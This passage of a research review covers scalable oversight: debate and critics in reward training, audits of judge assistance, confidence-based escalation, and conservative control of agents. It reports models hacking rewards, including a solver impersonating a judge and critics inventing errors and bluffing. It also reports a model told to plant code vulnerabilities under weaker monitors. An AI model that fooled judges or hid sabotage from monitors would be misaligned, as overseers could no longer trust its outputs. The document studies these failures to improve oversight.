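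None of the 12 combinations raised average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage, and the weakest judges lowered it drastically. The training recipe partly explains the lack of gains, because even rewarding only correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by only 5 points and gave the smaller one no clear improvement. But the recipe does not explain the losses. By step 150, plain feedback from the weakest judges had left the small model far worse than no training, so a scheme could beat that baseline without teaching the model anything.

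### Adding a critic to the reward

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested whether debate prevents this decline in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). The paper comes from the Google DeepMind group that compared four judges of different strength in 2024. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the AIME mathematics competition, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve 67% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

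The researchers compared three sources of reward for the model's solutions:

- **Judge alone.** The judge reads the solution and decides whether the final answer is correct.
- **Judge with a critic.** Before the judge decides, the same model, acting as critic, writes a short critique of the solution. The judge votes eight times. If a share r of the votes favours the solution, the solver earns r and the critic 1 − r. Training improves the model in both roles.
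- **Answer checker.** A program compares the final answer with the known one. This shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with the critic and 77.3% with the checker. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge and the checker, since adding the critic gained 2.1 of the 4.7 points. They put the probability that debate has a higher peak than the judge alone at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

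Comparing peak accuracy also makes training with the judge alone look better than it is. Without the critic, accuracy fell after its peak, and a developer who didn't have the correct answers would not know when to stop training. With the critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. The coefficient fell steadily without the critic, as the model found answers that fooled the judge, but stayed stable for much longer with it.

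In the transcripts, the model trained with the judge alone began to insert comments into its solutions that seemed to come from the judge or from an opponent. One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. The model answered 128 instead of 704 because it assumed that the ninth letter always arrives after lunch and is typed first. Its solution included a made-up opponent who "can't find flaws" and a made-up judge who called the logic clean, and the real judge accepted it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonations. The judge's own explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

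The model trained with a critic did not develop this habit, though it still took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. It learned more slowly because the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Using the judge alone may therefore work better for a short training run.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

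Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With this judge alone, the model hacked its reward faster. Adding a critic made the judge more reliable and the model more accurate, and letting the model reply to the critic improved both further. The reply had not helped the normal judge, but with the weakened judge it brought accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with a critic.

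This is better evidence that exchanging arguments helps than the one-off experiments, in which replies made no measurable difference. But the arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and wrote in capitals. The solver replied with capitals and accusations of its own. The judge still somehow paid more attention to the mathematics after reading both sides. Kenton and colleagues call this only a tentative point in debate's favour.

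In some runs, the players were also told to mislead the judge. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver's accuracy rose about as much as with an ordinary critic.

### When the critic exploits the judge

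A solver can keep improving even when its judge becomes less accurate, because many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and depend on right solutions earning more reward than wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of solutions are right and that a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 84% of the time. If a harsh critic then lowers these acceptance rates to 40% and 10%, the judge is right only 55% of the time. But a right solution is still 30 percentage points more likely than a wrong one to earn the reward, so the solver can keep improving.

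A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a similar result. They also trained a solver and a critic on maths problems under a weaker judge, and the solver's accuracy rose. With the weaker of their two judges, it ended between the results for the judge alone and those for an answer checker. But the critic learned to attack every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In four-turn debates, the critic would first agree with the solution, then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

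Kenton and colleagues avoided this outcome only by limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reducing its reward when it went over. In early runs without a limit, the critic's critiques grew long and it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the solver's accuracy collapsed in those runs. This fits the calculation above, because if the judge rejects nearly everything, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward and the solver has nothing to learn from.

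Asking the critic to be honest did not help. The standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and it behaved the same as a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton do not object to a one-sided critic in itself. They would even accept a critic that lies, as long as the solver ends up correct, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer when they deploy the model. They are less comfortable with the word limit, which might also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

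Several differences could account for the contrast between the two experiments:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the model in training |
| Problems | Similar to AIME, with clear room to improve | MATH, an easier set the model had nearly mastered |
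| Reasoning before answering | Hidden reasoning | Capped at 768 tokens to weaken the model |

Kenton and colleagues think the easier problems led Wells and colleagues to handicap their model. When most solutions are right, a critic also has few real errors to find, and bluffing may be its only way to win. The weaker judge probably made bluffing more effective, since the critic learned the same tricks more slowly against the stronger judge. The short critiques may matter most, because without them Kenton and colleagues' own critic took over too. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and Wells and colleagues' published curves come from a single random seed.

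The two experiments also differ less than they seem to. In both, solvers trained with a critic became more accurate than solvers trained on a weak judge alone, and critics learned to exploit the judge when nothing prevented it. Their results differ on whether the judge's verdicts stay reliable, which matters more if the developer wants to use the verdicts as labels than if the developer wants only the solver.

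### Does the critic have to learn too?

Training the critic makes it better at bluffing, so a developer might prefer to leave it fixed. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reported in 2026 that a fixed critic may be enough. The researchers drew 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then picked the ones that did best with the judge, without training any models. Picking from more solutions puts more pressure on the judge, much as longer training does.

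With the judge alone, this pressure lowered accuracy on programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on ARC puzzles. Adding an ordinary critic reduced the loss of accuracy on programming problems and formal proofs. Selecting the most effective critiques added almost nothing to accuracy. Letting the solver reply helped on programming problems and puzzles but hurt on proofs. The main results come from 28 problems, too few to detect a small benefit.

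Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in early runs, where training against a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes worse. The difference between selection and training may explain the disagreement. Selection can only choose from solutions the model already writes, whereas training can develop new ones that get past a fixed critic, as it does with a fixed judge. If so, a frozen critic would help at first and then less as training continues, but neither team tested that directly.

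A critic that can recognise errors still has to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, using known answers, and it learned to do so reasonably well. They rewarded another critic only when the judge reached the true verdict. That critic improved slowly, perhaps because the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too erratically for the critic to learn from them. The critic–judge gap, which best predicted one-off gains in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, may therefore overstate what a critic can contribute to training.

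### When the players are too weak to learn

These solvers and critics could all learn to win, but Guan and Hou (2026) found in *When Debate Fails* that smaller models may not be able to. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen's design for dealing with obfuscated arguments. A prover breaks a claim about a long story into smaller claims, an estimator gives each one a probability, and the prover picks the one to examine next. Much stronger models checked the final claims, so a weak judge was not the problem.

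Neither player learned reliably, so the training wasted computation but didn't produce a model that had learned to deceive. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate between 3-billion-parameter models, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator put each of them near 50%. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, rather than to the models' size. But they can't rule out size, since their largest model had only 8 billion parameters and trained for just 120 rounds.

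### Ahead of plain feedback, or behind?

Whether debate with short critiques beats training on the judge alone depends on how long training runs. The debate-trained solver learns more slowly at first, so it may trail a solver trained on the judge alone. It is ahead once the judge-alone solver passes its peak, and its lead grows as long as that solver keeps declining. This should happen sooner with a weaker judge, because a solver trained on a weak judge alone starts to decline sooner. In the early runs of debate without limits on the critic, accuracy collapses. This kind of debate is on course to do worse than plain feedback, but the runs don't show how many steps that takes.

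Critique-assisted labeling with a fixed critic matched plain feedback or did worse in Kenton and colleagues' runs, but did better than plain feedback in Arcadia Alignment's runs, which applied milder pressure. These results come from model judges, and human labelers might be better or worse than models at resisting a critic that bluffs.

Consultancy adds little in training, for two reasons. A solver rewarded for convincing the judge is already a kind of consultant, and the consultant that Arnesen and colleagues trained did not make its judge more accurate.

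Reward hacking would be a particular danger in recursive reward modeling, because each trained model helps to judge the next. No one has yet compared the method with plain feedback.

Peer prediction is the only market-style scheme with a comparable result. Qiu and colleagues used it to retrain a model, and this retraining beat a larger judge's direct ratings. It is unknown whether that lead would last through prolonged training, because a model might learn to exploit misconceptions it shares with the other models.

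## Can weakness be detected in time to fall back on plain feedback?

A developer who notices that an assistant has stopped helping can drop it and return to plain feedback. This limits the harm from any scheme to what a model has already learned from wrong verdicts. But wrong verdicts look much like right ones, so developers usually need a set of questions with known answers to notice the problem.

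### Auditing a scheme before use

On those questions, the developer scores the judge alone, the assistant alone, and the judge with the assistant's help. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the judge scores 70% alone and 65% with help, so the net benefit is −5 points. The assistant alone scores 60%. The assistant's own score helps explain the result. If the assistant is more accurate than the judge but its help changes nothing, the judge may be ignoring it, and better instructions might fix that. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends measuring the critic–judge gap on the intended kind of task before using debate to assign rewards.

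An audit applies only to the judge and assistant it tested. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with a 122-billion-parameter one, debate's advantage over plain feedback fell from 17 points of macro-F1 to under 4. Debate worked as well as before, but the new judge was much better on its own. People change too. Jain and colleagues found that the same assistance became harmful once practice had made their labelers more accurate. Developers therefore have to repeat the audit, and during training they need fresh answers from the current model.

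### How many questions an audit needs

In the example, help corrects 9% of the judge's verdicts and spoils 14%, so 23% change. If d is the share that change and δ is the net loss, the number of questions needed is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ².

The constants give the test an 80% chance of detecting a real loss and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With d = 0.23 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2275 / 0.0025, or about 714 questions. A slightly more exact formula gives 720.

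Many experiments on these schemes used a few hundred questions or fewer. With 200 questions, the typical result in this example would be 28 spoiled verdicts and 18 corrected ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test would detect the 5-point loss only 32% of the time with 200 questions and 44% of the time with 300. With 200, it reliably detects only losses of about 9 points or more. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which examines the same problem in tests of video models, concludes that finding no significant difference with 200 items "establishes very little".

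In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6 points as a debate judge. The result came from about 190 debates and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068), so the loss could be a real harm or due to chance.

Detecting smaller losses takes far more questions. If help changes the same 23% of verdicts, detecting a 2-point loss takes about 4,500 questions. If help changes only 10% of verdicts, about 300 questions are enough to detect a 5-point loss.

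These figures apply only if the judge answers the same questions with and without help. If each condition had its own set of questions, the developer would need about 1,370 per set. Kotawala (2026) found a similar saving in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. Across 40 comparisons between language models, the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as the usual formula for separate samples.

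A developer with few questions can also choose to use the assistant only if the audit shows that it helps. With a small audit, the developer will then often reject a useful assistant but rarely approve a harmful one.

### Comparing non-experts with experts

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit called sandwiching, which adds experts as a second reference point. Ajeya Cotra proposed the method in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants use the model to do the task as well as they can, without expert help, and stop when they are satisfied. Experts check the results only after the participants have stopped. This shows how much of the gap between participants and experts the model's help closed, and whether the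 participants could tell when they had succeeded.

A first trial used multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of experts. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model while they answered either exam questions from the MMLU set or questions from the QuALITY set about a long story they had only five minutes to consult.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
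| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The net benefit is large, at 18 and 28 points, but the trial was poorly suited to detecting harm. Each task had five participants, and the results exclude the one on each task who did best without the model, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Those two were more accurate than the model, so they were the participants its help was most likely to hurt. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching requires participants who lack some of the model's skill or knowledge, but acknowledge that doing so makes failures harder to observe.

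Participants were overconfident even though they also saw the right answer after each question, which an overseer would not see on a really hard task. On the 84 MMLU questions where their pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

### Scoring the incentive to be honest

A judge can be accurate even when the oversight scheme is bad. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical scheme in which the assistant picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school maths problems, so the judge would be very accurate. But the judge would also believe a lie, so the scheme does nothing to encourage honesty.

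Their benchmark runs each question twice, with the assistant arguing once for the true answer and once for a false one. Let p be the probability the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and r the probability it gives the false answer in the second. The agent score difference is

log p − log r.

If p is 0.8 and r is 0.6, the score is 0.29, so the assistant does better by being honest. If the judge always believes the assistant, p and r are both 1 and the score is zero.

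In a small trial, GPT-4o mini judged 100 school maths problems. The trial used a version of the score based on squared errors, with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 for plain feedback from the judge alone. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37. A single one-sided argument with no questions from the judge scored 1.23, so the conversation with the consultant seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

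Debate's score was lower with less persuasive debaters, which suggests that weak debaters have less reason to be honest. But the trial compared only five assistants, and debate's lead over the judge alone is small for a sample of 100 questions. The dishonest assistants were also ordinary models told to defend a wrong answer, and a model that set out to deceive might do it better.

### Falling back one question at a time

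An assistant may be reliable on some questions and not on others, so one rule is to accept its verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise leave the question to a person. This works only if the assistant tends to be more confident when it is right. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had models choose the better of two chatbot answers and compared the choices with people's. Mistral-7B, a small model, was more confident in a randomly chosen right verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Showing it examples from several annotators and averaging the resulting verdicts raised this to 63%.

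Jung and colleagues set the confidence threshold using 500 comparisons that people had already labelled. They started with a very high threshold and lowered it as long as an upper confidence limit on the error rate stayed within the target. Mistral-7B judged each comparison first. If its confidence was below the threshold, the comparison went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low. If GPT-4's confidence was too low as well, the system gave no verdict.

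The target was 90% agreement with people when comparing summaries. This system settled 55.7% of comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence reached 90% settled 89.6% of comparisons but met the target in only 42.0% of trials. When Mistral-7B was the only judge and the threshold was set by a simpler method, it settled only 5.6%. Most comparisons would then go back to people, as they should when the judge is weak.

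*SCOPE* (2026) develops the idea by adding an uncertainty measure that accounts for judges' bias towards one position. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) also builds on it, giving an unsure judge a second evaluation before it abstains. The error rate among accepted verdicts stayed within the target in every configuration tested.

A developer could instead offer help only when the judge is unsure. In Carro and colleagues' debates, people who began with low confidence gained about 4 points more than the others, although the difference could be due to chance. This rule would not protect a judge like Gemma-3-4B, which stayed confident even when it was usually wrong.

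People and AI can also rate separately, which avoids over-reliance because the people never see the AI's verdict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two versions. In the first, people and AI both rate every item and the developer combines the ratings. In the second, a rule decides who rates each item. Jain and colleagues tested the second version on 1,918 sentences. They ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed. If confidence was above 62%, the model's verdict stood. Otherwise, people decided by majority vote.

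The model alone was right 87.7% of the time, people's majority vote 80.6%, and the combination 89.3%. The combination beat the model because people were more accurate on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was low. Showing people the model's quotations, but not its conclusions, raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the 1.6-point gain over the model may be slightly overstated.

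When the model is weak, this rule does little harm if the model's confidence is low, because people then decide nearly everything. If the model is confident, the rule does harm, and nobody checks the sentences the model gets wrong.

### Adjusting caution after each mistake

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the same idea to an AI agent that takes a series of actions. A harmless default action, such as doing nothing, takes the place of plain feedback. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score U. Weaker models act as overseers and score each action too. The penalty Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the default. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

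U − λΔ,

where λ is the level of caution. After each action, λ changes by η × (loss − α), where the loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, α is the rate of harm the developer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to undo the effect of one harmful one.

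Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss exceeds α by at most an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of actions grows. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations and the overseers are weak, as long as the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default. With weaker overseers, λ has to rise further before it blocks harmful actions, and it blocks more useful ones as well, so in the long run weak overseers make the system less useful rather than less safe.

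In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a short, a medium and a long attempt at fixing each of 300 software faults. Half the time, it had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in the long attempt. Ten copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each attempt, and the short one was the default. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how many faults a developer would fix by choosing at random between the short and long attempts, in proportions that give the same rate of sabotage.

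| Rule | Sabotaged fixes accepted | Faults fixed | Faults fixed by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the short attempt | 0.0% | 12.0% | – |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the long attempt | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The sabotage rate stayed near or below the target, as the theorem predicts. But the overseers' reviews led to only one to four more fixed faults out of 300 than random choice did. Most of the safety came from a harmless default and from learning about each mistake.

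That second condition is hard to meet outside an experiment. The researchers knew which attempts contained sabotage, but in practice an undiscovered vulnerability would count as a harmless action and lower λ. The guarantee still holds if the reported losses contain some random error and delay, but not if harm consistently goes unnoticed. It also covers only the long-run average, and Overman and Bayati warn that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. Some tasks also have no harmless default, as in a test with text-based games, where the researchers had to use whichever available action broke the fewest ethical rules.

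### Passing the audit and failing in use

All these methods need known answers or observed losses, which exist mostly for tasks that are easier or that a program can check. A scheme can therefore pass its audit and still do harm where the developer uses it. Suppose a judge follows an assistant's advice half the time, whether the advice is good or bad. On the audit questions, the assistant is 80% accurate and the judge alone is 70% accurate, so the scheme adds 5 points to the judge's accuracy. On the harder questions the scheme is meant for, the assistant's accuracy falls to 55% and the judge's to 65%, so the scheme lowers the judge's accuracy by 5 points.

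Statistical guarantees don't close this gap. The guarantee Jung and colleagues prove assumes that new questions resemble those used to set the threshold. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work showing that such guarantees fail when the data change, unless someone verifies them again. Its own system switches to a stricter threshold for unfamiliar kinds of input, but a question can look familiar and still be much harder.

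One reply is that developers can test assistants on tasks that a judge may be unable to assess but the developer can still check, such as a long proof that a computer can verify or a program for which the developer holds hidden tests. Researchers can also make an easy task hard for the judge, as Bowman and colleagues did with the five-minute limit. If the net benefit shrinks as tasks get harder, the developer can stop using the assistant before the benefit reaches zero. However, these tests cover only harder tasks, not different kinds of task. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic because answers there can be checked, and they leave open whether their results carry over to work such as designing experiments, where the flaw may be a hidden assumption rather than an input that makes a program fail.

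Developers can also audit some of the real work, because they don't need a known answer for every question in the sample. If the judge gives the same verdict with and without help, that question doesn't affect net benefit, whatever the correct answer is. In the 720-question audit, experts would have to settle only the 166 or so questions on which the verdict changed. For questions that no expert can settle, the developer can only extrapolate from the hardest questions that experts could settle.
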